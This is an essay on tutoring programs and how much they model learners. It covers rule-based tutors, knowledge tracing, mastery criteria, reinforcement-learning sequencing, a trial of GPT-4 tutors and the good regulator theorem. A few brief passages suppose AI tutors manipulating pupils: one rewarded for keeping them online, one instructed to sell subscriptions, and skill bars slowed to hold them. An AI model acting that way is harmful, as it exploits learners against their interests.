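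The LISP tutor, an early Cognitive Tutor that taught a programming language, used a fixed rule to decide when a student was floundering. According to Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1996), in *Cognitive Tutors*, the rule applied if she made the same type of error three times at one step, or two errors that the tutor did not recognise. The tutor then gave her the next correct step with an explanation. The rule only required counting errors, whereas a human tutor might want to know what had confused her.

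Anderson and colleagues originally wanted their programs to interact with students as private human tutors do, but they gave this aim less weight over the years. Short, pointed error messages given immediately worked best, and the programs seemed to work better when they were presented as tools rather than as imitations of a person.

### Checking the result against constraints

SQL-Tutor teaches students to write database queries in SQL. It is the first tutor based on constraints, an approach that Stellan Ohlsson proposed, as Mitrovic and Ohlsson (2015) recount. Each constraint has one condition that determines when it applies and another that must then be true. For example, if a query asks for the titles of films, it must name the table that stores the titles. The program can check a query without information about how the student arrived at it. She can work in any order, and the program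 gives no feedback until she submits an answer. It then looks for constraints that the answer breaks. VanLehn reports that the program starts with minimal feedback and normally gives more with each new attempt, though the student can also choose how much help she wants.

In the algebra example, a constraint might require that if a pupil expands the left side of 3(2x − 5) = 9 into 6x and a number, the number must be −15. This catches 6x − 5 = 9 and also 6x − 8 = 9, which a pupil might write if she wrongly added 3 and 5. A designer who writes constraints therefore needs to know a lot about algebra but rather little about how pupils get it wrong. However, the message would be the same for both errors, whereas an error rule can address the particular mistake.

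Telling students when they are right can also help. *The effect of positive feedback* reports that students learned about twice as fast with a version of SQL-Tutor that did this as with the old version. The researchers added the messages because they reasoned that students are often unsure of a step even when it is correct, but a program can give such messages without representing anyone as uncertain.

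### Where the programs fall on the scale

| Part of the program | What it responds to | What it keeps about the pupil | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program: order of frames | Nothing about her | Nothing | 0 |
| Linear program: later rounds of the disk | Whether she marked each frame right | Which frames she has passed | 2 |
| Branching book | The answer she has just chosen | Nothing | 2 |
| SM-2 | Her grades for each card | An ease and a gap for each card | 2 |
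| Error rules | The step she has just entered | Her place in the solution | 2 |
| Constraints | The answer she has submitted | How many times she has tried | 2 |

Level 1 comes in only before the lesson begins, when a school chooses the spelling frames for eight-year-olds because of their age.

SM-2's set of eases is a learner model, but like the mark book it stays at level 2. The program only summarises the pupil's past grades in each card's ease and multiplies the card's last gap by it. It never estimates the chance that she knows the card. One could argue that SM-2 belongs at level 3, because scheduling a card for 38 days' time seems to imply that she will still remember it then. Wozniak also believed that a card's ease, once it had settled, roughly matched the rate at which its gaps ought to grow, which is a fact about memory.

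The Cognitive Tutors seem to fit level 2 better than level 4, but this is the least certain classification in the table. When a student's step could belong to more than one solution, the LISP tutor showed her a menu and asked which she intended. In an exercise that required two variables, for example, it asked which she was about to create. Anderson and colleagues wrote that the tutor needed to know the student's intentions at all times in order to follow her, and attributing intentions, which are goals, belongs to level 4. But the program used her choice only to select which line of its own solution to compare with her next step, so the choice was one more answer to match. It could not have inferred her goal if she had declined to say, or used it to predict what she would do elsewhere.

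The Cognitive Tutors also estimate which skills a pupil has learned and use those estimates to choose later problems. This method, called knowledge tracing, belongs to level 3. An evaluation of the whole program therefore tests both knowledge tracing and the error rules.

### What the evaluations found

Skinner admitted in 1958 that nobody had yet evaluated teaching machines on a large scale. Nearly 200 undergraduates at Harvard and Radcliffe had worked through about 1,400 frames on human behaviour in a median time of 14.5 hours. Most said they learned more with less effort than usual, but the researchers did not test them on the material.

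Later reviewers had more evidence. Weatherly et al. (2015) cite reviews from 1978, 1980 and 1982 as signs that programmed instruction became more effective as its technology improved. Kulik, Kulik and Cohen (1980), in *Effectiveness of Computer-based College Teaching*, combined 59 evaluations and found a small but statistically significant gain in students' results. *Individualized Systems of Instruction in Secondary Schools* combined 51 studies of individualised teaching systems and found only a small effect on achievement and no significant effect on critical thinking. Teachers may use such systems in many forms, so this result is weak evidence about programmed lessons in particular.

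The LISP tutor provides the best test of step-checking by itself. In 1984, Anderson and colleagues taught a short course in which some students did the exercises with the tutor and others did them in an ordinary programming environment. The tutor's group finished 30% faster and scored 43% higher on a test afterwards. In a later laboratory study, students with the tutor finished 64% faster and scored 30% higher. Everyone in both studies worked through a fixed set of exercises, so choosing problems according to each student's estimated knowledge cannot explain the gains.

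Anderson and colleagues thought that scores differed only because students without the tutor never solved some of the exercises. Given enough time, those students might have caught up. If so, the tutor helped mainly by keeping students from getting stuck, much as a leader ant saves its follower a long search.

Results in schools depended more on circumstances. In the 1986–87 school year, pupils who each had a computer with a geometry tutor scored 14 points higher on an 80-point test than pupils of the same teacher without it, after allowing for earlier algebra grades. This difference was more than one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. Pupils who shared a computer scored only 4 points higher than those without the tutor, which could have been chance. A newer geometry tutor helped only the pupils of a teacher who worked closely with the project. With the tutor,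 that teacher's pupils completed an average of just over five proofs out of eight, while pupils who lacked the tutor, that teacher or both completed just over three.

An early algebra tutor used rules for algebra but had no measurable effect. It displayed each calculation as boxes within boxes, and pupils probably could not see how to apply this to the ordinary lines of working they had to write on paper for the test.

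The largest trial tested a later course, Cognitive Tutor Algebra. Pane and colleagues at the research organisation RAND randomly assigned schools to use it or keep their usual course. According to Aleven's summary, the trial included 147 schools and more than 19,000 students. In the second year, high school students on the new course scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on a standardised test, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Aleven gives no figure for the first year. The gain might have been smaller then, since Anderson and colleagues report that teachers took about a year to become comfortable with a tutor.

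Random assignment makes this trial better evidence than the earlier school studies, but it tested a whole course, and the software was only part of that course. *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (2026) reports that students in these courses spent about 40% of their time using the software with guidance from teachers and 60% in lessons that teachers led. The trial combined error rules with knowledge tracing and with teachers who could think about what their pupils believed, so it does not show how much the error rules would achieve alone.

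Comparisons with human tutors need similar care. VanLehn cites a well-known claim that expert human tutors produce extremely large gains, which others often put at two standard deviations. In a 2016 review, Kulik and Fletcher note that the studies behind this figure combined tutoring with special materials and procedures that required pupils to master each part before moving on, so none of them measured tutoring alone. Earlier reviews that Kulik and Fletcher cite, including one of pupils tutoring other pupils in mathematics, found average gains of 0.40 and 0.60 standard deviations. These still exceed the 0.21 in the algebra trial, but the tests and pupils differed too much for a direct comparison.

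The first evidence for the constraint-based approach came from a small study. According to the University of Canterbury, 20 students used SQL-Tutor for a single two-hour session in its first evaluation. They had already attended about six lectures on SQL and practised for four weeks. A session this short can expose gaps in the constraints, but it can't show much about what students learn.

The LISP results are the most relevant to the idea that good teaching requires a model of the learner's mind. Students learned a difficult skill faster with a program that matched their steps to written rules. But they also attended lectures or read a text, so the program did not have to introduce the subject.

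### How pupils get past the rules

A pupil who doesn't want to work out a step can get the answer from a tutoring program that gives the next step on request. She clicks for one hint after another until the program tells her what to type. If the program checks only whether the step is correct, it can't detect that she learned nothing from it. Similarly, a leader ant can't distinguish a follower's tap from an experimenter's tap with a hair.

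Aleven reports a study of a geometry tutor with complete data on 95 high school students. Those who asked for more hints did worse on a later test (a correlation of −0.47), and those who spent longer on each hint did better (0.34). Students who asked for more hints had also done worse on a test beforehand (−0.56), and weak students need more help, so the first correlation does not show that hints do harm. The second is more suggestive, because time spent on each hint was only weakly related to the earlier test. Students may learn from a hint if they read it, but probably not if they rush past it to the answer.

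In the same study, researchers tried a remedy that did not change the program's rules. Some students filled in a paper diary about which skills they thought they had mastered, and others kept a diary without this self-assessment. The first group asked for about a third fewer hints and spent about 40% longer on each one. They also did somewhat better on problems like those they had practised, but the difference was borderline and weakened once the researchers allowed for earlier scores.

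Another weakness is that students mark their own answers. A student using Skinner's disk can mark a wrong answer right, and the frame will not return. With SM-2, she can give herself a 4 for an answer she only half remembered, and the card may not come up again for more than a month. A follower ant that comes back too soon also gets a worse lesson, but unlike a student, it isn't trying to impress a teacher or finish a session. These programs work best for students who want to learn and can judge their own answers honestly.

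Tutors that follow fixed rules can also reject good work. In one of Anderson and colleagues' examples, a student began a loop with a value that would have been correct for counting up, but the tutor redirected her because the exercise was for practising counting down. The early tutors accepted only steps that belonged to a solution the designers had foreseen, although later ones were more lenient. VanLehn describes an "incorrect" step as one that the tutor should comment on to meet its teaching goals, so the label need not mean that the step was mistaken. Instructors at two US Air Force bases disagreed about which steps were correct in Sherlock, a program for teaching electronic repairs, because one base prioritised saving time and the other saving parts. The designers had Sherlock explain the drawbacks of each choice instead of calling it wrong.

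## Tutoring programs that estimate what a pupil knows

A program that counts correct answers treats a lucky guess as progress and a typing mistake as failure. Knowledge tracing, the level 3 method used in the Cognitive Tutors, is designed to allow for both.

### How knowledge tracing works

*Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes the method in a tutor for programming languages such as Lisp. The tutor divides the subject into small if-then rules, treats each as a skill, and keeps an estimate of the probability that the student has learned it. In every section of the course, the student first does a fixed set of exercises covering the new rules. The tutor then gives extra exercises until each probability is at least 0.95. The 25 students in the study did 40 required exercises and an average of 23 extra ones, with the number of extra exercises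 ranging from 1 to 49.

The calculation assumes that a student either has or has not learned a skill, with nothing in between, and that she never forgets it. (*StanBKT* (2026) sets out a more general version that allows for forgetting.) It needs four probabilities for each skill. Designers estimate them from the records of earlier students, but the values here are invented:

| Probability | Meaning | Value |
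|---|---|---|
| Start | She had already learned the skill before the first question | 0.3 |
| Learn | She learns it at any one question, if she had not already | 0.1 |
| Guess | She answers correctly without having learned it | 0.2 |
| Slip | She makes a mistake despite having learned it | 0.1 |

After each answer, the program uses one of two formulas to revise its estimate, L. It then adds the chance that she has just learned the skill:

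```
if the answer is right:
    E = L × (1 - slip) / (L × (1 - slip) + (1 - L) × guess)

if the answer is wrong:
    E = L × slip / (L × slip + (1 - L) × (1 - guess))

new L = E + (1 - E) × learn
```

The first formula is easier to follow when applied to 1,000 pupils. At the start of the lesson, 300 of them know the skill, and 270 of those answer the first question correctly. Of the 700 who don't know it, 140 guess correctly. Pupils who know the skill therefore gave 270 of the 410 correct answers, so a pupil who answers correctly has a probability of 270/410, or 0.66, of already knowing it. If she didn't already know it, there is a 10% chance that she has just learned it, which raises the estimate to 0.69.

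Suppose Ada answers every question correctly, while Ben makes one mistake:

| Question | Ada | Estimate for Ada | Ben | Estimate for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.69 | Right | 0.69 |
| 2 | Right | 0.92 | Right | 0.92 |
| 3 | Right | 0.98 | Wrong | 0.63 |
| 4 | – | – | Right | 0.90 |
| 5 | – | – | Right | 0.98 |

Ada passes after three questions, as she would under a rule requiring three correct answers in a row. Ben passes after five. The counting rule would reset his tally to zero after his mistake, so he would need a sixth question. Knowledge tracing passes him sooner because his first two answers made it likely that he knew the skill, and therefore that the mistake was a slip.

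With these values, three correct answers in a row are enough, whatever came before them. Even a long series of errors cannot push the estimate below about 0.11, because the calculation assumes that a pupil may learn at any question, including one she gets wrong. From there, three correct answers raise it to 0.43, then 0.80, then just over 0.95. In this example, knowledge tracing works like the counting rule with an allowance for pupils who slip after a good start. Other values would make the rule stricter or looser. For instance, if pupils could easily guess the answers, each correct answer would raise the estimate by less.

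### What the number represents

An estimate of 0.63 means that the program calculates a 63% chance that Ben has learned the skill, not that he has learned 63% of it. The program treats the skill as either learned or not. Its only data about Ben is his list of right and wrong answers, the same list that the counting rule uses. The calculation also uses four probabilities that describe pupils in general.

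Later versions include some information about the individual student. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes a tutor that adjusts the four probabilities for each student, using the number of errors she made on the required exercises. It can therefore treat one student as a faster learner than another, or as more likely to slip. This information still describes only her answers in general and does not explain why she gives them.

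Knowledge tracing gives a low estimate for multiplying out brackets both to a pupil who always multiplies only the first term and to one who has never seen brackets. A teacher would want to treat these pupils differently, but knowledge tracing records only that both were wrong. Corbett and Anderson acknowledged in 1992 that their tutor could follow how well a student handled symbols but could not directly follow whether she understood them.

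Their own course contained an example. Lisp stores data in lists, which can contain other lists. Early exercises use only simple lists, so a student can manage some of them by thinking of a list as something like a shopping list. She may pass that section without grasping how lists fit inside one another, and get into trouble later. There were signs of this in the results. Students who needed more exercises to reach the 0.95 threshold did worse on the quiz (a correlation of −0.44), which should not have happened if the threshold had brought everyone to the same level.

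In a later study of 25 students, the method predicted that they would complete an average of 90% of exercises correctly across three tests, but they completed 83%. Corbett and colleagues favored the explanation that some students had learned rules that worked only in the tutor. One such rule would be to try whichever command the on-screen display did not yet show as mastered. The overestimate tended to be larger for students with weaker factual knowledge of Lisp (a correlation of −0.63). Low effort was an unlikely cause, because students who fell short of the prediction had spent more time on the test than the others. Forgetting did not explain the error either, because its size was unrelated to how long ago students had studied the material.

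The estimate predicts performance on similar exercises fairly well, but it is a poor guide to what the student thinks. This also makes it less useful to someone trying to manipulate the student.

A dishonest lender who saw that a pupil's estimate for calculating percentages was 0.1 might offer her a loan with a misleading interest rate, expecting her to miss the trick. Low skill is a kind of vulnerability, so the estimates can be misused. But the lender could not learn from them whether she wanted money, whom she trusted or how she would react to pressure.

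The tutor could do less with the estimates than the lender, because it can only use them to set another exercise or move the student on. If a knowledge-tracing tutor had the reversed objective that Kumar and Garrabrant worried about, it would make students practise what they already knew and skip what they did not. That would be bad teaching, but the tutor would have no information it could use to work out how to deceive anyone.

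The display of the estimates is more open to abuse. The Cognitive Tutors show them as bars in a "Skill Meter", and an observer in a Pittsburgh school found that pupils competed to fill the bars first. A company that wanted to keep pupils on its program for longer could make the bars rise more slowly. This would exploit the pupils' competitiveness, which the estimates don't cover, and it could work just as well if the bars measured nothing.

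### Whether the estimate works better than a count

A program that estimates what pupils know may help them for reasons unrelated to the estimate, such as giving them more practice. To isolate the estimate's contribution, researchers have to compare it with a simpler way of making the same decision, which is usually when to let a pupil move on. *Conceptual Issues in Mastery Criteria* explains that every rule for making this decision summarises the pupil's answers in a number and compares it with a threshold. The number can come from a model of her knowledge or from a simple statistic, such as how many answers she has just got right in a row.

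Kelly, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defining Mastery*, compared the counting rule with knowledge tracing, using data from ASSISTments, an online tutoring system. They first looked at 287 pupils who had made no errors and had answered three questions in a row correctly. The counting rule would pass them all, and 258 of them (90%) got the next question right. Knowledge tracing, with its threshold of 0.95, would have given 32 of them more practice, which was mostly unnecessary because 27 of those 32 also got the next question right.

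The next question is a weak test of what a pupil knows, because it resembles the ones before it. Kelly and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial in which some pupils practised until they had three correct answers in a row and others until they had five. Everyone then answered a transfer question, which applied the skill to something new. The researchers also calculated whether knowledge tracing would have passed each pupil. A rule classified a pupil correctly if it passed her and she got the transfer question right, or if it did not pass her and she got it wrong.

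| Rule | Pupils | Passed, then right | Not passed, then wrong | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three in a row | 37 | 17 | 4 | 57% |
| Five in a row | 37 | 16 | 11 | 73% |
| Knowledge tracing at 0.95 | 74 | 31 | 9 | 54% |

Knowledge tracing did no better than counting to three. Counting to five looks better than either, but with 37 pupils in each group, the gap between 57% and 73% could easily be chance. Counting to five also did little for learning, since 19 of 37 pupils under that rule answered the transfer question correctly, compared with 17 of 37 under counting to three. No pupil in the trial practised under knowledge tracing, so the comparison tests how well it judges pupils, not how much they would learn with it.

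Pelánek and Řihák (2017), in *Experimental Analysis of Mastery Learning Criteria*, studied the same decision using both simulated and real pupils. They returned to it in a longer article, *Analysis and design of mastery learning criteria* (2018). They found that the choice of a model matters less than where the threshold is and which data the rule uses. They recommend a simple statistic called an exponential moving average, which is a running score that gives recent answers more weight:

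```
if the answer is right:  new score = 0.7 × old score + 0.3
if the answer is wrong:  new score = 0.7 × old score
```

The weights in this version, along with the starting score of 0 and the pass mark of 0.65, are invented to suit Ada and Ben. Ada's scores are 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66, so she passes after three questions. Ben's are 0.30, 0.51, 0.36, 0.55 and 0.68, so he passes after five. The score is at level 2, yet each pupil passes after the same number of questions as with knowledge tracing. The two methods can disagree about pupils with longer and more mixed records, but a program can allow for a slip like Ben's without estimating what the pupil knows.

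Changing the threshold can matter as much as changing the method. Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025) asked in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* whether 0.95, still the most familiar threshold, is high enough. They applied knowledge tracing to the records of 543 pupils who used Rori, a WhatsApp mathematics tutor with users in seven African countries. Pupils who finished one lesson with an estimate of at least 0.98 answered 83% of the next lesson's questions correctly, compared with 69% for those who finished between 0.95 and 0.98.

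Much of that gap arose because more able pupils reach higher estimates. Once Zhang and colleagues allowed for differences between pupils and between problems, it shrank to about four percentage points. Rori did not require pupils to reach a threshold before moving on, so the study cannot show that extra practice would have brought pupils with lower estimates up to the same level. If a designer raised the threshold to 0.98, Ada would still pass after three questions. Ben's estimate after five is 0.977, so he would need to answer a sixth, as he would under the counting rule.

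These comparisons give little reason to think that estimating knowledge leads to better decisions about when a pupil should move on, but they don't show that the estimate is useless. A teacher can read a list of skills with a probability beside each one more easily than a list of answers. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason real tutoring systems still use knowledge tracing, even though newer methods predict pupils' answers better.

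### Programs that learn what to teach next

The order of lessons might matter more than when each one ends. A reinforcement learning program searches for a good order by trial and error. Its designers define a reward, such as a point for every word the pupil remembers on a later test, and the program adjusts its choices to increase that reward. The resulting policy can be at level 2 if it uses the pupil's answers, or at level 3 if it uses an estimate of what she knows.

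In 1972, the psychologist Richard Atkinson tested an early program of this kind that taught German vocabulary. For each student, it classed each word as unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned, then presented the word most likely to become permanently learned. Students taught this way did 108% better than students who saw the words in random order. Students who chose which words to study did 53% better than the random-order group.

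By 2019, researchers had compared learned sequences with alternatives in about 40 studies, and the learned ones did significantly better in more than half. They did better in 11 of 14 studies of vocabulary and other sets of separate facts, but no study found a clear advantage for connected material, such as the parts of a mathematics course. A program teaching connected material has to learn how each topic affects the others, which may take far more data than a school can supply.

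Of the 24 studies that favoured learned sequences for at least some pupils, 17 compared them only with random orders or other sequences that nobody had shown to work well. Doing better than a random order shows that order matters, but not that a program has to estimate what a pupil knows to find a good order. A comparison with SM-2, the fixed flashcard rule from 1987, would be more informative. Lindsey and colleagues (2014) came closer to such a test. Their program did better than two schedules that a language teacher might use, one that spread the units of vocabulary over time and one that taught them in blocks.

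A sound theory of memory helped most. Two of the vocabulary studies that found no benefit had used a model that ignored forgetting. In another, a model based on psychological theory, with no values fitted to data, did better than Atkinson's fitted one. These theories describe how memory works in people generally, so a program that relies on them can estimate when a typical person is likely to forget a word, but it has no information about what a particular pupil wants or believes.

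Some programs do not estimate separate skills. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* describes one that learns how to assign activities in an online course without anyone first labelling the skills each activity teaches. It compared well with two other ways of assigning work when learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout were considered together. Such a program revises its policy as results come in, and it can improve without estimating what any learner understands.

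Learned sequencing has a risk that fixed rules lack, because the program learns to increase whatever its reward measures. In a recent experiment with engineering material, a program learned to bring learners to mastery in about 25 steps instead of 37. But it did not represent forgetting, and it came to rely mainly on quizzes, contrary to what research on lasting memory recommends. A program rewarded for keeping pupils online could cause more troubling problems by learning what keeps them there.

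### Language models as tutors

Knowledge tracing can show that a pupil has probably not learned to add fractions, but it cannot talk to her about it, as a language model can. Language models learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing, including textbooks, arguments and advice. As a result, they draw on a broad model of people in every lesson. Nobody built that model for teaching, and it also helps them persuade people.

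Some systems combine the two. *BEAGLE* (2026) describes a system in which a language model plays a student learning to program. The system tracks each skill with the same formulas as the Lisp tutor, then passes each estimate to the language model as one of three labels: unknown (below 0.3), partial (0.3 to 0.7) or mastered (above 0.7). Estimates of 0.35 and 0.65 therefore get the same label. The language model has to supply much of what the label leaves out, such as the mistakes that someone with partial knowledge might make. A tutor built this way would draw its understanding of people from the language model, and the estimates would add only a label for each skill.

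Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested what such a model does for real pupils. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school took part during ordinary mathematics lessons. A teacher first went over a topic, and the pupils then practised it in one of three ways:

- with their notes and textbook only;
- with GPT Base, a chat program that ran on the language model GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT;
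- with GPT Tutor, which used the same language model but added written guidance for each problem.

The guidance, which teachers had helped to write, gave the correct solution, listed common mistakes and suggested hints for dealing with them. It also included instructions for the program to help pupils step by step without giving away the answer. After practising, every pupil took an exam on the topic without books or programs.

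| Practised with | Practice score, compared with notes and textbook | Exam score, compared with notes and textbook |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Pupils often just asked GPT Base for the answer. Rule-based tutors have the same problem with pupils who click through the hints, but a chat program gives the whole solution in one reply. GPT Base could hold a conversation about fractions or functions, but pupils learned less with it than with a textbook.

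Both programs used the same language model, and so the same model of humans, so the difference between them must come from the written guidance. The guidance changed several things at once, and the trial can't show which mattered. Refusing to give pupils the answer probably protected their learning, since they had to do some of the work themselves. Giving the program the correct solution must have helped too, because GPT-4 on its own solved only about half of these problems correctly. Newer models make far fewer such errors, so GPT Base might do less harm today, but it might also do more, because pupils would have even less reason to check its answers.

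Like Crowder's branching books, the guidance contained prewritten replies to likely mistakes. The language model matched what the pupil typed to the prepared hint and put the hint into words. It could also respond to mistakes nobody had predicted.

GPT Tutor had a broad human model, expert hints and the ability to discuss every step. Even so, pupils who used it did no better in the unaided exam than pupils with a textbook. This was one trial with a few practice sessions, and a longer course might have turned out differently. But it shows that a broad human model is not enough for good teaching, whether or not some kinds of teaching need one.

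Pupils also misjudged how much the programs had helped them. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor believed they had done better in the exam than they had. Fluent explanations and high practice scores can make pupils feel that they are learning, without any intent on the program's part. As in Kumar and Garrabrant's warning about audits, people's approval was weak evidence, so a school that chose its software by asking pupils how much they had learned would have had no warning about GPT Base.

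The guidance changed what the language model did but removed none of its abilities, which matters for the inseparability claim. GPT Tutor still had the model of people that lets GPT-4 write a persuasive message. Different instructions could have told it to sell pupils a subscription, and it would have done that better than a flashcard program. Fixed guidance can make a general model teach more like a rule-based tutor, but does not make it as limited. The guidance protects pupils only while the program follows it and the people who write it are honest.

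The trial does not show how much the human model contributed to the lessons with GPT Tutor. Researchers could test this by giving the same solutions and hints to a program that has no language model and matches each wrong answer to a prepared hint, as the Cognitive Tutors do. If pupils taught by either program did equally well in a later exam without help, the teachers' hints would explain the result. If pupils with GPT Tutor did better, especially those who made mistakes that the teachers had not predicted, that would be evidence that a model of the learner's mind improves some teaching.

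## Whether a fixed rule hides a model of the learner

The teachers described so far fit their pupils well. A meerkat helper gives safer prey to pups whose calls sound young, the ones a live scorpion would hurt. An error rule in an algebra tutor produces the same wrong line that many pupils write. A critic can argue that the rule fits because natural selection or a designer put knowledge of the learner into it, and that people who call the teacher mind-blind have overlooked this model.

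If the critic is right, the meerkats and the simple programs show only that the model of the learner can be outside the teacher's head, not that good teaching can do without one. An artificial example helps to test this, because it is simple enough that we can list every assumption about the learners that a lesson depends on.

### A lesson in two examples

A post office charges a higher rate for heavy parcels. A trainee has 1,000 parcels lined up from lightest to heaviest and has to learn where the higher rate begins, which is at parcel 638. She knows that there is a single cut-off and that both rates occur among the parcels, so the cut-off could be in any of 999 places.

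She could find the cut-off by asking questions. If she asks about parcel 500 and learns that it is cheap, she can rule out the first half of the row. Each further question about the middle of what remains halves the possibilities again, so she needs about ten questions (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If she saw the parcels and their rates in random order, she would need to see 667 of them on average to be sure. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs to show her only two examples, that parcel 637 is cheap and that parcel 638 is expensive.

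*A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) uses the same kind of cut-off to argue that teaching needs its own theory. A learner's error shrinks slowly with random examples and halves with each well-chosen question the learner asks, but a teacher needs only two examples to show the cut-off, however long the row is.

The two parcels are a teaching set, a set of examples that leaves only one hypothesis open to any learner who rejects hypotheses the examples contradict. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, which became a journal article in 1995, call this a teaching sequence and use it to measure how hard a subject is to teach:

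```
teaching dimension of a class of concepts
    = the number of examples in the smallest teaching set
      for whichever concept in the class needs the most
```

For single cut-offs, the teaching dimension is two examples. Goldman and Kearns require the lesson to work for every learner whose guesses fit the examples, and they do not assume that the teacher knows how the learner reasons. This requirement excludes private codes. If a teacher and a trainee agreed beforehand that the teacher would point to the last cheap parcel, one example would be enough. But a trainee who did not know the code would learn only that this parcel is cheap.

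In *A Computational Model of Teaching*, Jackson and Tomkins extended this work to teachers that choose examples for one particular learner. They allowed the teacher and learner to cooperate, provided that no dishonest teacher could make the learner accept a hypothesis that the examples contradict. According to Goldman and Kearns, the teacher still has to rule out every hypothesis but one. With that safeguard, knowing the individual learner does not let the teacher leave out any necessary example.

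### What the two examples assume

The parcel lesson is at level 0 because it uses no information about this trainee. But it assumes that all trainees expect a single cut-off, take in and remember both examples, and drop any idea the examples contradict. The lesson can fail if any of these assumptions is false.

| What goes wrong | What the trainee has to go on | Possibilities left |
|---|---|---|
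| Nothing | 637 is cheap, 638 is dear | 1 |
| She ignores the first example | 638 is dear | 637 |
| She remembers 638 as 683 | 637 is cheap, 683 is dear | 46 |
| She swaps the two rates | 637 is dear, 638 is cheap | 0 |
| She thinks the heaviest parcels may be cheap again | 637 is cheap, 638 is dear | 363 |

A teacher that only repeats the lesson cannot notice any of these failures. A teacher at level 2 could ask about parcels 637 and 638 after the lesson and repeat the examples if an answer was wrong. This would catch most lapses of memory, but not the trainee in the last row, who would answer both questions correctly and might still charge too little for the heaviest parcels. A third example, showing that parcel 1,000 is expensive, would correct her mistake, but a teacher would have little reason to include it without knowing that some trainees think this way.

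Goldman and Kearns give a class of concepts in which the number of examples a teacher needs depends heavily on what learners consider possible. To illustrate with coins, suppose learners know that at most one of 1,000 is fake. A teacher can show that coin 400 is the fake with one example. To show that all the coins are genuine, the teacher has to go through all 1,000, because any coin left out might be the fake. If learners already know that exactly one coin is fake, one example is always enough.

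School subjects work in a similar way. The expression 3(2x − 5) reveals whether a pupil multiplies only the first term in the brackets, but 1(2x − 5) does not, because the wrong method also gives the right answer, 2x − 5. An author who knows about this mistake can choose the first expression and print it in a book that gives every pupil the same lesson.

The critic is therefore right that a fixed lesson depends on facts about learners, and that an author who knows those facts can write a better one. But the lesson need not contain a model of learners, because the two parcels would work just as well if the teacher had picked them by luck.

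### The claim that every good regulator is a model

A well-known theorem from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) seems to support the critic who says that a fixed rule hides a model of the learner. A regulator is anything that acts to keep outcomes steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. A teacher who keeps tasks at a suitable difficulty is also a regulator, so if the title is right, every teacher who does this well is a model of the pupil.

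The theorem concerns a system whose state varies, a regulator that acts, and an outcome that depends on both. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy (uncertainty) of the outcome, H, is as low as possible. The proof has four steps:

1. Take a regulator that achieves the lowest possible H. Suppose that, when the system is in one particular state, the regulator's actions sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another.
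2. It could favour the action that leads to the more common outcome. The outcomes would then be less evenly spread, which would lower H.
3. Nothing can lower H any further, so the supposition was false. In each state, all the regulator's actions must lead to the same outcome.
4. If it still varies its actions within a state, the variation achieves nothing. The simplest of the best regulators therefore takes one fixed action for each state.

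This regulator's action is a function of the system's state, which is enough to make it a model in the theorem. Imagine a simplified meerkat group in which half the pups are weak and need disabled prey, and half are strong and need live prey. A helper that always gives the right kind produces the same outcome every time, so H is 0. If the helper is wrong one time in ten, H is 0.47 bits. The perfect helper follows a list with two entries, "weak: disable" and "strong: leave alive", and by the theorem's definition it is a model of the pup. But nobody could use the list to predict when a weak pup will grow strong, or what the pup will do if a larger animal appears.

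Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain must model its environment to keep its owner alive efficiently. They also stated limits that their paper's title leaves out. Some equally successful regulators are not models, although these are needlessly complex. They also admitted that "model" has so many possible definitions that someone could make a claim like theirs true by adjusting the definition.

Critics think the good regulator theorem defines a model too loosely. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so a regulator that copied the state as its output would count as a model. His repaired version shows only that the regulator behaves as if it had first worked out the state, not that it does so. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that a regulator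 could count as a model by taking the same action in every state. Skinner's first round of frames, which never varies, would then be a model of every pupil who used it. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main theorem correct but trivial.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, but they change what it means to have a model. In their version, an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. These beliefs are part of the observer's description of the system, and they may be trivial. Even a doorstop has a model in this sense, because an observer can say it believes the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. The doorstop has only one state, so this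 belief never changes.

Teachers differ in how much they model the learner. A lesson at level 0 involves little or no model, while a program that revises its estimate of a pupil's knowledge after each answer models the pupil to some extent. If the critic means only that an observer could describe a meerkat helper as having beliefs about pups, the critic is right. But an observer could also describe a doorstop as having beliefs, so the description is not evidence that the helper models the pups' minds.

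### When a model becomes unavoidable

Wentworth also asks when a regulator has to build a model. A teacher might read a pupil's file on Monday and have only her notes to go by on Tuesday. If she knows her only task will be to choose an exercise, the note "exercise 12" is enough. But if the task could be anything from choosing an exercise to calming the pupil before an exam, her notes must include everything in the file that could affect any of those decisions.

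Wentworth proves that, if the possible tasks are varied enough, the shortest notes a regulator can keep and still make the best decisions are equivalent to the probability of each possible state of the system, given what the regulator has seen. Such notes are a model in a much stronger sense, but the proof requires a regulator that makes perfect decisions and stores nothing it does not need.

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of smaller goals. Its decisions need not be perfect, but it must succeed at least some fixed fraction as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that such an agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for several different things. In this proof, it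 means an approximation of the probability that a given action, in a given state, leads to each possible next state.

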